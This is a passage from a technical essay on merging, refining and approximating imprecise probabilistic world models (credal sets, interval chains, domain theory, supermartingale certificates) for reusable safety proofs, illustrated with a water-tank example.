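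Merging needs only linear constraints, but combining independent components requires polynomial constraints because the probability of each pair is a product. The independent combination always refines the merge, but the merge does not always refine the independent combination. In one of Pedersen's examples, two components each take a certain step with probability 0.6. If they are independent, both take it with probability 0.36, but the merge also admits a system in which both take it with probability 0.4.

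Checking many chains for conflicts can be slow. According to *Consistency and Refinement for Interval Markov Chains*, deciding whether an arbitrary number of interval chains have a common implementation is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the worst cases take exponential time. The pairing of states suggests why, since ten chains with ten states each have ten billion combinations. A modelling team can avoid much of this computation by agreeing on one set of states in advance, because it then has to test only one credal set per model for each state and action.

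### Two other orders

Suppose the engineer is choosing a gauge for the tank rather than a model of it. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell ranked one experiment above another if its results let anyone decide at least as well, whatever their prior beliefs or stakes. Equivalently, one can imitate the lower-ranked experiment by adding noise to the results of the higher-ranked one. This *Blackwell order* ranks gauges by how much their readings reveal about the tank, while the information order ranks models by what they rule out.

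Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, show that the Blackwell order is a lattice if the hidden state has only two possible values, but not if it has more. Their counterexample can be read as two gauges that each show red, amber or green. The cells give the probabilities of the three colours, in that order:

| Tank | First gauge | Second gauge |
|---|---|---|
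| Dry | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Normal | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Overflowing | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

Any rule for sounding an alarm based on a gauge's colour gives three probabilities of an alarm, one each for when the tank is dry, normal and overflowing. For one gauge, the triples that all such rules can produce form a solid called a *zonotope*, and each face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. If the two gauges had a greatest lower bound, its zonotope would have to be the intersection of theirs. But this intersection has triangular faces, which lack that symmetry, so it is not the zonotope of any gauge.

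Least upper bounds can fail to exist for the same reason. Each corner of the intersection corresponds to a yes/no gauge. Both original gauges are at least as informative as each of these, but there is no least gauge with that property. If the tank had only two states, the solids would be flat polygons, and every polygon with the required symmetry would come from some gauge.

As with interval tables, the intersection exists as a set, but no object of the permitted kind represents it. One can still look for a number instead of an object. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) defines the *union information* of several sources as the least information needed to do at least as well as each of them on every decision. This minimum amount can exist even when no single gauge is least in the order.

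In some other orders, every merge exists. Infra-Bayesianism researchers have proposed *ambidistributions* to describe which parts of a system an agent controls, which follow known odds and which are unpredictable. An ambidistribution assigns a value to every payoff so that raising a payoff never lowers its value, multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number multiplies its value by the same number, and adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its value. The lower expectation of a credal set also meets these conditions, but it is always concave, while an ambidistribution need not be. An example of an ambidistribution that may not be concave is the value of a game in which the agent tries to raise the expected payoff and an opponent tries to lower it.

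One ambidistribution ranks above another if it gives every payoff at least as high a value. Not all of the theory has written proofs, but this order can easily be shown to be a complete distributive lattice. Taking the higher of two values for every payoff preserves all three conditions, and so does taking the lower. This also works for infinite collections, because the value of a payoff always lies between its smallest and largest amounts. The lattice is distributive because maxima and minima of numbers distribute over each other.

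The incompatible forecasts [0.01, 0.05] and [0.08, 0.12] therefore have a least upper bound among ambidistributions. It assigns a value of 0.95 to a payoff of 1 on days without overflow, from the first forecast, and 0.08 to the same payoff on days with overflow, from the second. No credal set could guarantee both values, because they add up to 1.03. These values make sense for an agent who can choose which forecast comes true. The engineer can't choose, and would overestimate the tank's safety by using this bound as a world model.

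The same operation can also give a weaker guarantee than the ordinary merge. The model with "dry" at least 0.3 guarantees no overflow with probability at least 0.3, and the model with "normal" at least 0.6 guarantees it with probability at least 0.6. The operation keeps the higher bound, 0.6, while the intersection guarantees 0.9. An engineer who believes both models should therefore intersect them, even though the lattice always supplies an upper bound.

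### When models contradict each other

An empty merged model satisfies every worst-case claim, so a proof checker would correctly accept both that overflow has probability at most 0.001 and that it has probability at least 0.999. Excluding the empty set from the order doesn't prevent this if a developer's software joins two lists of constraints and proves claims from them without checking that they are consistent.

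A conflict in one entry of a large world model can be even harder to notice. Suppose the two models are incompatible only about running the pump at full speed during a storm, so the merged set for that entry is empty. A program that computes the highest risk of overflow over an empty set may return zero or minus infinity. A planner that minimizes worst-case risk would then choose full speed because the models are incompatible there.

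A simple safeguard is to store a *witness* with every merge, meaning one distribution for each state and action that satisfies all the constraints. Finding a witness may take some computation, but anyone can check one by substituting its numbers into the constraints. A witness proves only that the models are consistent with each other, and they may all still be wrong.

In constraint Markov chains, a procedure called *pruning* handles conflicts of this kind. If a merged state has no permitted distribution, pruning sets the probability of reaching it to zero and deletes it. This may leave an earlier state without a permitted distribution, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. If the initial state is deleted, the specifications have no common implementation.

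Pruning is reasonable for a machine that hasn't been built yet, because the builder can make sure it never enters the deleted states, but it is risky for a model of the world. If two hydrologists disagree about what happens at high water, pruning produces a model in which the water never gets high, even though it still could. A verifier for world models should therefore report any state that pruning would delete, unless both models had already ruled it out.

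Models that only just agree also deserve suspicion. The forecasts [0.01, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.10] merge to exactly 0.05, a very precise model, but there would be no merge if either forecaster moved the shared endpoint slightly away from the other's interval. A merge that is much narrower than the original models may result from good independent evidence, or it may be a sign that one of them is slightly wrong.

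When a merge fails, the most informative response is to report which constraints conflict. For the forecasts [0.01, 0.05] and [0.08, 0.12], the upper limit of 0.05 conflicts with the lower limit of 0.08. For the three experts, the three minimums of 0.4 conflict with the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Linear programming can identify such conflicts automatically, because whenever linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, such as 1.2 ≤ 1.

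In its 2026 thesis, ARIA asks for this kind of merge failure and for the system to keep unsuccessful branches in the record. A report does not give the engineer a model to use in the meantime, but it sometimes shows that the sources addressed different questions, for instance if one forecast was for summer and the other for the flood season. Giving the model a separate state for each season then removes the conflict without discarding either forecast.

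Another option is to use the hull, the join from the previous section, which for these two forecasts is [0.01, 0.12]. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) likewise reserves the union for cases where some unidentified source may be unreliable. The hull can be very imprecise, though. If the engineer has reason to believe that at most one of the three experts is wrong, it is better to merge every pair of experts and take the hull of the three results. This limits the probability of overflow to 0.6, whereas the hull of the three original models allows values up to 1.

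In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026) study agents that switch between intersection and union. Each agent's belief is a non-empty set of states that it considers possible. When two agents meet, they divide the size of the intersection of their beliefs by the size of the union. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, both adopt the intersection. Otherwise, they adopt the union. For example, {*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃} and {*s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄} share two of four states, so their ratio is 1/2. With a threshold of 0, the agents adopt the union only if their beliefs share no states.

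In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a threshold above 0 could make learning more accurate when most of the population began with a strong bias towards false beliefs. This supports some caution about intersecting beliefs that barely overlap. But the agents kept receiving evidence from their environment, which could later correct a bad merge. The developer of a safety-critical system may not be able to correct one before deployment.

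Automatic switching also conflicts with the information order, even with a threshold of 0. Merging [0.01, 0.05] with [0.03, 0.10] gives [0.03, 0.05]. If the second forecaster then refines its forecast to [0.08, 0.10], the rule switches to the hull and gives [0.01, 0.10]. The result becomes less precise after an input becomes more precise, so a safety proof that relied on the earlier merge may fail.

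The sequence of merges matters too. Take the forecasts [0.01, 0.05], [0.08, 0.12] and [0.04, 0.09]. Merging the first two and then adding the last gives [0.04, 0.09], but merging the first and last and then adding the middle one gives [0.04, 0.12]. Team members who merge the same three files in different sequences would get different world models. Plain intersection has neither problem, which is a good reason to let a merge fail and have a person decide what to do.

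The remaining response is to weaken a source by enlarging its set until the models overlap. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to enlarge sets of possibilities this way. The smallest enlargement is a poor choice. If we extend both [0.01, 0.05] and [0.08, 0.12] by 0.015 at each end, they meet only at 0.065. Both forecasters ruled that number out, yet it is the only possibility left in the merged model.

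Weakening a source is more defensible when the reason is unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the second forecaster used records from only a few wet years, and properly allowing for this changes the forecast to [0.04, 0.12]. The merge is then [0.04, 0.05], and a reviewer can examine the reason for the allowance separately from the proof.

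## Refining in stages: limits and finite approximations

A world model in daily use is never final. Each month of gauge readings may narrow the range of probabilities it gives for the tank overflowing, and several teams may be narrowing that range in parallel. Intersection merges any finite number of versions, but if the revisions never end, the versions may or may not approach a limiting model. If they do, and that model is safe enough, a proof of safety might become possible after finitely many revisions, or only in the limit, which is never reached in practice.

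### When a limit exists

A *directed family* is a collection of models that contains, for any two of its members, a member that refines both. The simplest case is a sequence of successive refinements, but teams working in parallel also produce a directed family if they keep merging their versions. An order is *directed complete* if every directed family has a least upper bound, which is the family's limit. For example, suppose the *n*-th model in a sequence bounds the probability of overflow within [0.03 − 0.02/*n*, 0.03 + 0.1/*n*]. The first interval is [0.01, 0.13], the tenth is [0.028, 0.04], and the limit is exactly 0.03.

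The limit of a directed family of credal sets is the intersection of all its members, provided that the intersection is not empty. Compactness guarantees that it is not. If closed subsets of a compact set have an empty intersection, then some finite number of them already do. This cannot happen in a directed family, because any finite number of members have a common refinement in the family, which is a non-empty set contained in all of them. With finitely many outcomes, every credal set is compact, so every directed family has a limit.

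The family must be directed. Any two of the three experts' models could be merged, for example, but all three had no common member. The sets must also include their boundaries. If the *n*-th model required the probability of overflow to be above 0 and below 1/*n*, each model would allow some probabilities, but no probability would satisfy them all.

The argument extends to continuous quantities if the space of states is compact, for example the water levels from 0 to 10 metres. The set of probability distributions on such a space is also compact, if we count two distributions as close when continuous payoffs have similar averages under both. Edalat and colleagues build their domain of credal sets on this fact.

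When the state has no upper limit, every model in a sequence of refinements can be consistent even though no distribution fits them all. Suppose the state is the number of requests waiting in a queue, and the *n*-th model requires only that the queue holds at least *n*. Each model refines the one before and has a witness, such as a queue of exactly *n* requests. But no distribution fits all the models, because under any one distribution the probability of at least *n* requests shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, while the *n*-th model requires it to be 1. A team that checked each model separately for consistency would not find this problem.

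One repair is to add a state called "overloaded" above all the numbers. The space is then compact, and the limit is a queue that is certainly overloaded. Another is to bound the average queue length. If the average is at most 100, the probability of at least *n* requests can't exceed 100/*n*, so the 101st model has no witness and the consistency check fails there.

### Approximation and Scott continuity

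Model A *approximates* model B, written A ≪ B and read "A is way below B", if every directed family whose limit refines B has a member that refines A. In other words, any series of refinements that gets to B in the limit must already refine A after finitely many steps.

Approximation is a stricter relation than refinement. The interval [0.01, 0.05] approximates [0.02, 0.03], but [0.02, 0.05] does not, even though [0.02, 0.03] refines it. The models [0.02 − 0.01/*n*, 0.03] converge to [0.02, 0.03], but every one of them allows some value below 0.02, so none of them refines [0.02, 0.05]. The coarser interval needs a margin at both ends, except at 0 and 1, because no probability lies beyond those. A developer who wants to be sure of reaching a given precision in finite time should therefore choose a target slightly coarser than the expected limit.

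A directed-complete order is a *continuous domain* if every element is the limit of the elements that approximate it. For credal sets over finitely many outcomes, the sets with finitely many corners, all with rational coordinates, are enough to approximate the rest. A computer can store each of these sets as a finite list of numbers.

For a *Scott-continuous* function, refining the input never makes the output less precise, and the output for the limit of a directed family is the limit of the outputs. For example, a check might return "safe" if the upper end of the interval is at most 0.05 and "unknown" otherwise. Its result never changes from "safe" to "unknown" when the model becomes more precise. However, it returns "unknown" for every model [0.01, 0.05 + 0.01/*n*] and "safe" for their limit, so it is not Scott-continuous. The check becomes Scott-continuous if it requires the upper end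 to be strictly below 0.05.

Rounding needs similar care. Suppose a program stores probability intervals to two decimals and rounds outward to stay sound. If it leaves an upper end of 0.03 unchanged, the rounding is not Scott-continuous, because upper ends of 0.031, 0.0301 and so on all round to 0.04 while their limit stays at 0.03. A Scott-continuous version always moves each end outward, unless it is already 0 or 1, so [0.02, 0.03] becomes [0.01, 0.04].

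### Which safety proofs arrive after finitely many steps

Take a directed family of credal sets over a compact metric space of states, a closed set *H* of harmful states and a threshold *t*. If the upper probability of *H* in the limit model is strictly below *t*, then it is already strictly below *t* at some finite stage.

To prove this, suppose that the upper probability of *H* is at least *t* at every stage. From each model, collect the distributions that give *H* a probability of at least *t*. Since *H* is closed, harmful states can converge only to harmful states, so any limit of these distributions also gives *H* a probability of at least *t*. Each collection is therefore closed. None is empty, because some distribution in each model attains the upper probability of a closed event. The collections shrink as the models become more precise, so by compactness some distribution belongs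 to all of them. It also belongs to the limit model and gives *H* a probability of at least *t*, which contradicts the assumption.

Edalat and colleagues prove that the maximum exists and use the same compactness step in a more general continuity result, from which this theorem follows. In the example with intervals [0.03 − 0.02/*n*, 0.03 + 0.1/*n*] and a threshold of 0.05, the sixth model is the first to succeed, with an upper end of about 0.047. The theorem does not provide an estimate of the number of stages needed, because that depends on how fast the evidence comes in.

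The strict inequality also matters. The limit of the models [0.01, 0.05 + 0.01/*n*] meets the requirement "at most 0.05", but none of the models does. If the true risk is right at the threshold, more data may never produce a proof, so developers who expect this would do better to make the tank safer.

The theorem fails if the harmful set is open. Let the state be the depth of water on the floor beside the tank, in metres, and suppose the *n*-th model requires only that the depth lies in [0, 1/*n*]. Any depth above 0 counts as harm. At every finite stage the depth may be 1/*n*, so the upper probability of harm is 1. In the limit the depth is certainly 0, so the probability of harm is 0.

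The specification needs a positive cutoff, because adding the boundary to the harmful set would turn "above 0" into "at least 0", which always holds. If harm instead means a depth of at least one millimetre, the harmful set is closed, and the 1,001st model is enough to prove that harm is impossible. With only finitely many states, such as dry, normal and overflow, every set of states is closed and this problem doesn't arise.

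The same thing can happen in a simple dynamic model of a reservoir, adapted from an example by Edalat and colleagues. The reservoir's level runs from 0 to 1. On a dry day the level falls to a third of its value, and on any other day the gap between the level and 1 shrinks to a third of its size. If dry days have probability 0, the reservoir is exactly full in the long run. If they have any positive probability, the long-run probability that it is exactly full is 0. In a sequence of models where the *n*th bounds the probability of a dry day by 1/*n*, the upper probability that the reservoir is not completely full in the long run is therefore 1 at every stage, but 0 in the limit.

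### Events with uncertain boundaries

Edalat and colleagues let events, as well as probabilities, be imprecise. They represent an event by a pair of disjoint open sets (O₁, O₂). The event certainly happens in O₁, certainly doesn't happen in O₂, and is undetermined everywhere else. They use open sets because a finite measurement can confirm that a state lies in one. Because the complement of an open set may not be open, a separate open set has to represent "certainly not".

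Suppose the engineer knows only that the tank's rim is between 4.9 and 5.1 metres high. Then O₁ contains all levels above 5.1 metres, and O₂ contains all levels below 4.9 metres. A more accurate survey of the rim enlarges both sets, which refines the event.

For a credal set *K*, the probability of the event lies in the interval

[min σ(O₁), 1 − min σ(O₂)],

where σ ranges over the distributions in *K*. Let *K* have two corners, which are again enough to check. One gives probability 0.02 to levels above 5.1 metres and 0.95 to levels below 4.9 metres, and the other gives 0.01 and 0.97. The interval is then [0.01, 0.05]. If the undetermined region always has probability 0, the formula gives the ordinary lower and upper probabilities of the event.

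The map from credal sets and events to intervals is Scott-continuous, so refining the model or the event never widens the interval, and the intervals converge to the one for the limit. Continuity holds despite the trouble with open harm events because the upper end counts every state outside O₂ as possible harm, and those states form a closed set. For water on the floor, O₂ can contain no depth other than 0, and the only such open set is the empty set. The interval in the limit is therefore [0, 1], although the actual probability of harm is 0. The map is continuous only because it gives a less precise answer in such cases.

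Conditional probability works similarly. Let V = (V₁, V₂) be a hypothesis and O = (O₁, O₂) the evidence, with σ(O₁) > 0. For a single distribution σ, the interval is

[σ(V₁ ∩ O₁) / (1 − σ(O₂)), 1 − σ(V₂ ∩ O₁) / (1 − σ(O₂))].

The lower end is the total probability of the cases in which both the hypothesis and the evidence are certain, divided by the largest probability the evidence could have. For a credal set, the interval runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end over all its distributions.

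In Edalat and colleagues' example, a sensor measures a quantity *x* that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The sensor certainly reads "high" if *x* is above 0.6 and certainly doesn't if *x* is between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1, a fault may cause a false "high" reading. The hypothesis that *x* is in a critical range certainly holds between 0.8 and 0.85, and certainly fails below 0.7 and above 0.95. After a "high" reading, the interval for the hypothesis's probability runs from 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 to 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

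This answer is sound but could be tighter. The highest conditional probability is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, which occurs when the critical range is as wide as possible, from 0.7 to 0.95, and the sensor never gives a false reading. The formula gives 0.7 because it divides by 0.5, which assumes that the fault produces "high" readings, but never counts those readings against the hypothesis.

Edalat and colleagues also give four rules for deriving such bounds from finite information. One rule says that if σ(V₁ ∩ O₁) > *p*₁ and σ(O₂) > *p*₂ for rational numbers *p*₁ and *p*₂, then the lower end is above *p*₁/(1 − *p*₂). For the sensor, the estimates 0.049 and 0.49 give a lower bound of about 0.096, and closer estimates give bounds as close to 0.1 as we like. A matching rule gives an upper bound on the upper end, and the other two derive bounds on σ from bounds on the conditional probability.

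The rules are sound, so every bound they yield is correct. They are complete only in the sense that the best bounds converge to the two ends of the formula's interval. For the sensor, they will never establish an upper bound of 0.625.

Bayes' rule gives a tight interval when its inputs can vary independently. The probability of a disease after a positive test rises with the prevalence and the test's sensitivity, and falls as the false-positive rate rises, so its extreme values occur at the ends of the input intervals. In another of Edalat and colleagues' examples, the prevalence is 1–5%, the sensitivity 85–95% and the false-positive rate 1–10%, which puts the probability of disease between 7.9% and 83.3%. Using the midpoints of all three intervals gives 33.6%, without showing how wide the range is.

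### World models that contain world models

Infra-Bayesianism researchers showed in 2021 that inframeasures fit into the same framework. The information order compares inframeasures payoff by payoff, as the order on ambidistributions does. An inframeasure is a Scott-continuous function from payoffs to values, so if a sequence of payoffs rises towards a limit, the values rise towards the value of the limit.

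If the payoffs don't rise, the value of their limit can differ from the limit of their values. Suppose a pipe one metre long has a leak at an unknown point. The *n*-th payoff is 1 everywhere except in a narrow dip around the point 2⁻ⁿ metres from one end, where it falls to 0. At any fixed point the payoff is eventually 1, so the limit is 1 everywhere and has value 1. But the leak could always be at the bottom of the dip, so every payoff has value 0.

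The main result is that, over any compact metric space, the inframeasures whose value never changes by more than the largest change in the payoff form a bounded-complete domain with a countable basis. A countable basis means that countably many elements are enough to approximate all the others. The same result holds over any domain of this kind, so the construction can be repeated. Credal sets also form such a domain. They are safer for merging models, because the larger domain of inframeasures has a top element that guarantees the maximum payoff. Contradictory models therefore have an upper bound there, as they do among ambidistributions.

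Repeating the construction makes it possible to define a type of model in terms of itself. For example, a world model *M* could take an action and return an inframeasure over pairs, each consisting of an observation and another world model for what happens next:

*M* ≅ [Actions → Inframeasures(Observations × *M*)].

Domain theory solves this equation in stages, much as Scott treated the factorial. It starts with a single model that contains no information. Substituting it for *M* on the right-hand side gives models of one step, and substituting those gives models of two steps. The limit contains models that run forever, and models with finitely many steps can approximate each one. This works because pairs, functions and inframeasures all stay in the same class of domains. The construction proves that the type exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to compute with it.

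Mainstream domain theory studies previsions, which are close relatives of inframeasures. *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) relates previsions to the models that combine probability and nondeterminism through sets.

### The problem with single distributions

Exact probability distributions over a domain are much harder to handle than sets of distributions. In 1989, Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin introduced the *probabilistic powerdomain*, the domain of these exact distributions. One distribution ranks above another if it gives at least as much probability to every property that a finite stage of computation can confirm.

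This order can lack merges even when the underlying domain has them. Suppose a log may contain the entry "rain", the entry "pump failed", both or neither, with fuller logs ranking higher. One distribution gives probability 0.5 to a log with only "rain" and 0.5 to an empty log. A second does the same with "pump failed" in place of "rain". One upper bound of these two distributions gives 0.5 to both entries together and 0.5 to an empty log. Another gives 0.5 to each entry alone. A least upper bound would have to be below both of these bounds. Being below the second, it could never have the two entries together, so its probability of a non-empty log would have to be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But being below the first, it could give a non-empty log a probability of at most 0.5. The two distributions therefore have no least upper bound, just as no table of intervals could express the merge of the rain and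 pump models.

Jones proved that the distributions over a continuous domain form another continuous domain. But a programming language that treats functions as data also needs the functions between two domains to form a domain of the same kind, and the functions between two continuous domains may not form a continuous domain. Researchers therefore looked for a smaller class closed under both constructions. According to *Domains XII*, only two known classes remained as candidates. In an *RB-domain*, Scott-continuous roundings with finitely many possible outputs can approximate every element, as outward rounding does for intervals. In an *FS-domain*, a rounding may have infinitely many outputs, but some member of a fixed finite set must always lie between the output and the input.

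In *The Troublesome Probabilistic Powerdomain*, Jung and Tix (1998) gave a counterexample to the argument in a published proof that had appeared to settle the matter for RB-domains. The search for a suitable class became known as the Jung–Tix problem. They proved positive results only for distributions over finite trees, with the root at the bottom or at the top.

The problem remained open until 2026, when *Characterizing finite posets whose probabilistic powerdomain are RB-domains* (Chen, Kou and Lyu, 2026) classified the finite orders for which RB-domains work. *A note on probabilistic powerdomains, RB-domains, and bc-domains* (Chen, 2026), which extends the result to infinite orders, states that these finite orders are exactly the trees with the root at the bottom. The log is not such a tree, because two paths lead from the empty log to the full one, so RB-domains do not work for it.

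Chen, Kou and Lyu (2026), in *Finite-valuation approximable structures*, found a class of domains that is closed under pairs, functions and probability distributions, and that contains every bounded-complete domain with a countable basis. They approximate each domain in the class using distributions over finite orders, where the total probability of a distribution may be less than 1.

That left open whether the probabilistic powerdomain of every FS-domain is also an FS-domain. *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains* (Xi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) proves that it is when the original FS-domain has a least element. The proof reduces the probabilities slightly before rounding, which leaves room to round them up to a finite grid without exceeding the original distribution. It also adds small amounts of probability at a few fixed points. Without these additions, moving probability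 to a more informative outcome could make the rounded distribution less informative.

Language designers had already worked around the problem before these results. For example, Di Gianantonio and Edalat's *A Cartesian closed category for random variables* replaced distributions with random variables, which are functions from a fixed source of randomness to the domain of outcomes. World models that use credal sets over a compact space of states did not need the problem solved either. Still, the domain of such credal sets belongs to Chen, Kou and Lyu's new class, because it is bounded complete and has a countable basis. A modeller can therefore assign probabilities to several imprecise world models, such as 0.7 to one hydrologist's and 0.3 to another's, and remain within a class of domains that also supports functions.

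## Reusing a safety proof after a model or component is refined

Suppose a developer has proved from model A that the tank overflows with probability at most 0.06, and new gauge readings then narrow A to A′. The limit still holds, because the upper probability of overflow cannot rise when the credal set shrinks. Here it falls from 0.05 to 0.03. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them, uses a similar argument to avoid repeating work.

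### The transfer theorem

Most world models cover many steps, and a refined model often has more states than the original. Let *h* map each fine state to its coarse state, as before. Let K(s, a) be the coarse model's credal set for state s and action a, and let K′(x, a) be the refined model's. An upper limit on harm under a policy π carries over to the refined model if three conditions hold:

- In every fine state x, the policy takes the action π(h(x)).
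- Every harmful fine state maps to a harmful coarse state.
- For that action a, h sends every distribution in K′(x, a) into K(h(x), a).

To prove this, let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps, starting from coarse state s. It is 1 if s is harmful. Otherwise V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max Σ p(t) Vₖ(t),

where the sum runs over the next states t, and p ranges over K(s, π(s)). Let V′ₖ(x) be the same quantity in the refined model. We show by induction that V′ₖ(x) ≤ Vₖ(h(x)).

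If h(x) is harmful, the right-hand side is 1, so the bound holds. If h(x) is not harmful, then neither is x, and both sides are 0 when k = 0. In the induction step, V′ₖ₊₁(x) is the average of V′ₖ under some distribution q in K′. By the bound for k, replacing each V′ₖ(y) with Vₖ(h(y)) cannot lower this average, and the result is the average of Vₖ under h(q). Since h(q) belongs to the coarse credal set, that average is at most Vₖ₊₁(h(x)). The bound holds for every k, so it also holds for the probability that harm ever occurs.

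The conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose a hydrologist splits "normal" into "low" and "high", and an engineer then makes the pump run faster when the water is high. That is a new policy, and the old proof covered only one pump setting for all normal levels. Or suppose a regulator starts to count water within 10 centimetres of the rim as harm. Some harmful states in the refined model then map to "normal", which the old proof treated as safe. The theorem also covers only upper limits on harm. A claim that some good outcome remains possible can fail after a refinement.

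### Why certificates survive

Many safety proofs rest on a *certificate*, a function that anyone can check state by state. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) uses a region I of acceptable states and a function V that is never negative. Inside I, the expected next value of V must not exceed its current value, which makes V a *supermartingale*. Outside I, V must be at least 1. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most the starting value of V. For example, if V starts at 0.02, that probability is at most 2%, because a higher chance of reaching 1 would push the expected value of V above 0.02. Control engineers often call such functions *barrier functions*.

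Suppose the tank has levels 0 to 10 and overflows at 10. Each hour the level rises by one with probability at most 1/3 and otherwise falls by one, and the run ends if the tank is empty. Let V(s) = 2ˢ⁻¹⁰. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so if the probability of a rise is exactly 1/3, the expected next value is 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V. If the probability is lower, the expected next value is less than V. A run that starts at level 4 therefore overflows with probability at most V(4) = 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016.

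When the model is a credal set, the inequality must hold for every distribution in it. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) requires this over an *ambiguity set* of distributions around an estimated one, and *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) develops similarly robust barrier certificates. If the set shrinks, the inequality must hold for fewer distributions, so the same V still works. If the refined model has more states, V(h(x)) is a certificate for it.

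The developer can skip finding V, which usually takes the most work, and only has to check that the new model satisfies the three conditions and that its starting state maps to one the old bound covers. The old bound may be looser than necessary, though. If new readings cap the probability of a rise at 1/4, the old certificate still gives a bound of 0.016, while a new search could find 3ˢ⁻¹⁰, which gives about 0.0014.

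A developer can also recheck the inequality directly instead of comparing models, which sometimes works even when the new model doesn't refine the old one. If the original model put the probability of a rise in [0.2, 1/3] and new evidence puts it in [0.1, 0.25], neither interval contains the other, but V satisfies the inequality for both. If the new evidence allows a probability of 0.35, the expected next value can be 1.025 V, so the developer needs a new certificate.

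Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, build one certificate for a whole region of unknown parameters by treating the parameters as part of the state. The certificate therefore also applies to any smaller region within it. In their running example, a controller can add at most 0.6 to a position at each step, while an unknown drift between −1 and 1 and random noise of unknown scale also change the position. Their algorithm can return a strategy that depends on the parameters as well as the position, which the controller can use only if it can find out the drift. Narrowing the drift to [−0.2, −0.1] preserves the proof but doesn't determine which action the controller should take. The proof also assumes that the drift stays fixed throughout a run, so it does not cover a model in which the drift can change at every step.

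### When a controller also chooses

The theorem applies to a policy fixed in advance, but often a developer has proved only that some good strategy exists in the coarse model and wants to use it in the refined one. Suppose the strategy opens a spill gate during storms, and an inspection then shows that the gate has rusted shut. The revised model allows fewer behaviours, so it would count as a refinement if we compared only behaviours, but the strategy no longer works. Refinement may therefore remove only the environment's options, not the controller's.

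*Alternating refinement relations* (Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and colleagues, 1998) made this precise with *alternating simulation*, which pairs coarse states with fine ones. For every action the controller has in the coarse state, it must have a corresponding action in the fine state. Every fine state that the environment can then produce must be paired with a coarse state that the coarse model allows after the original action. In plain terms, according to *A Simpler Alternative* (2022), the refined model's controller is at least as powerful as the original's, and its environment is at most as powerful.

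A program can test this in polynomial time by starting with all pairs of states and deleting those that violate the condition until nothing changes. Comparing only the histories each model can produce is a weaker requirement, but testing it takes at least exponential time in the worst case. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) includes a standard example of the difference. For the tank, suppose that whether the day will be wet or dry is settled unobservably at dawn in the coarse model, but stays open until noon in the refined model. Both models produce the same histories, but no coarse state after dawn has both possibilities open, so the simulation fails. A failed test therefore does not prove that the strategy no longer works.

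Even if the test succeeds, it may not give a controller that anyone can build. In an example adapted from *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015), the water is high in two exact states. Valve 0 lowers the level in one and valve 1 in the other. The coarse model combines them into a single state, "high", in which valve 0 works. Alternating simulation holds because the controller may translate the coarse model's "valve 0" into whichever valve works in the exact state. But if the sensor shows only "high", the controller can't tell which valve to open. The translated controller may also have to run the coarse model internally to track the matching states, and such models can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

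Reissig and colleagues avoid both problems with *feedback refinement relations*. Any action available in the coarse state must be available in the fine state, and the controller must use the same action. The coarse model must allow every coarse reading that the sensor could give after the action. If each fine state has only one coarse reading, this is Dalrymple and colleagues' condition for a sound abstraction, with ⪯ as inclusion.

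The coarse controller can then run on the real system with only the sensor added, and it produces no behaviour absent from the coarse model. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that if every controller carries over this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. These relations can be chained, so a team can verify each revision against the previous one.

Their systems have sets of possible outcomes but no probabilities. The transfer theorem above has similar conditions for credal sets, since its policy also depends only on the coarse state and takes the same action in both models. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the more flexible alternating version to models with sets of transition probabilities and continuous states and actions.

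### Models that are only close

A new model can be close to the old one without refining it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the two models' distributions for the next state are within e of each other by this measure in every state, then under the same policy the probability of harm over T steps differs by at most T × e. This is because we can replace the old model with the new one a step at a time, and each of the T replacements changes the probability of any event by at most e. *Efficient Approximation of Optimal Control for Markov Games* (2010) proves a similar lemma, in which the total error is at most the sum of the errors in each interval.

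With e = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the difference is at most 0.01, so a proved limit of 0.05 becomes 0.06. With hourly steps for a year, the bound grows to 0.876, which is too loose to be useful. The true difference is often much smaller. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that bounds of this type approach 1 over long periods because they assume the maximum error throughout, even for runs that have already reached the goal and can no longer add error.

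The measure of closeness also matters. Suppose two models each spread the next state's probability evenly over 10,000 states, with no states in common. No single state's probability differs by more than 0.0001, but the total variation distance is 1. If all of one model's states lead to overflow and none of the other's do, the models disagree completely about overflow after two steps. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) warns that a published notion of approximate equivalence has the same defect, with an error that can reach 1 in two steps however small the tolerance.

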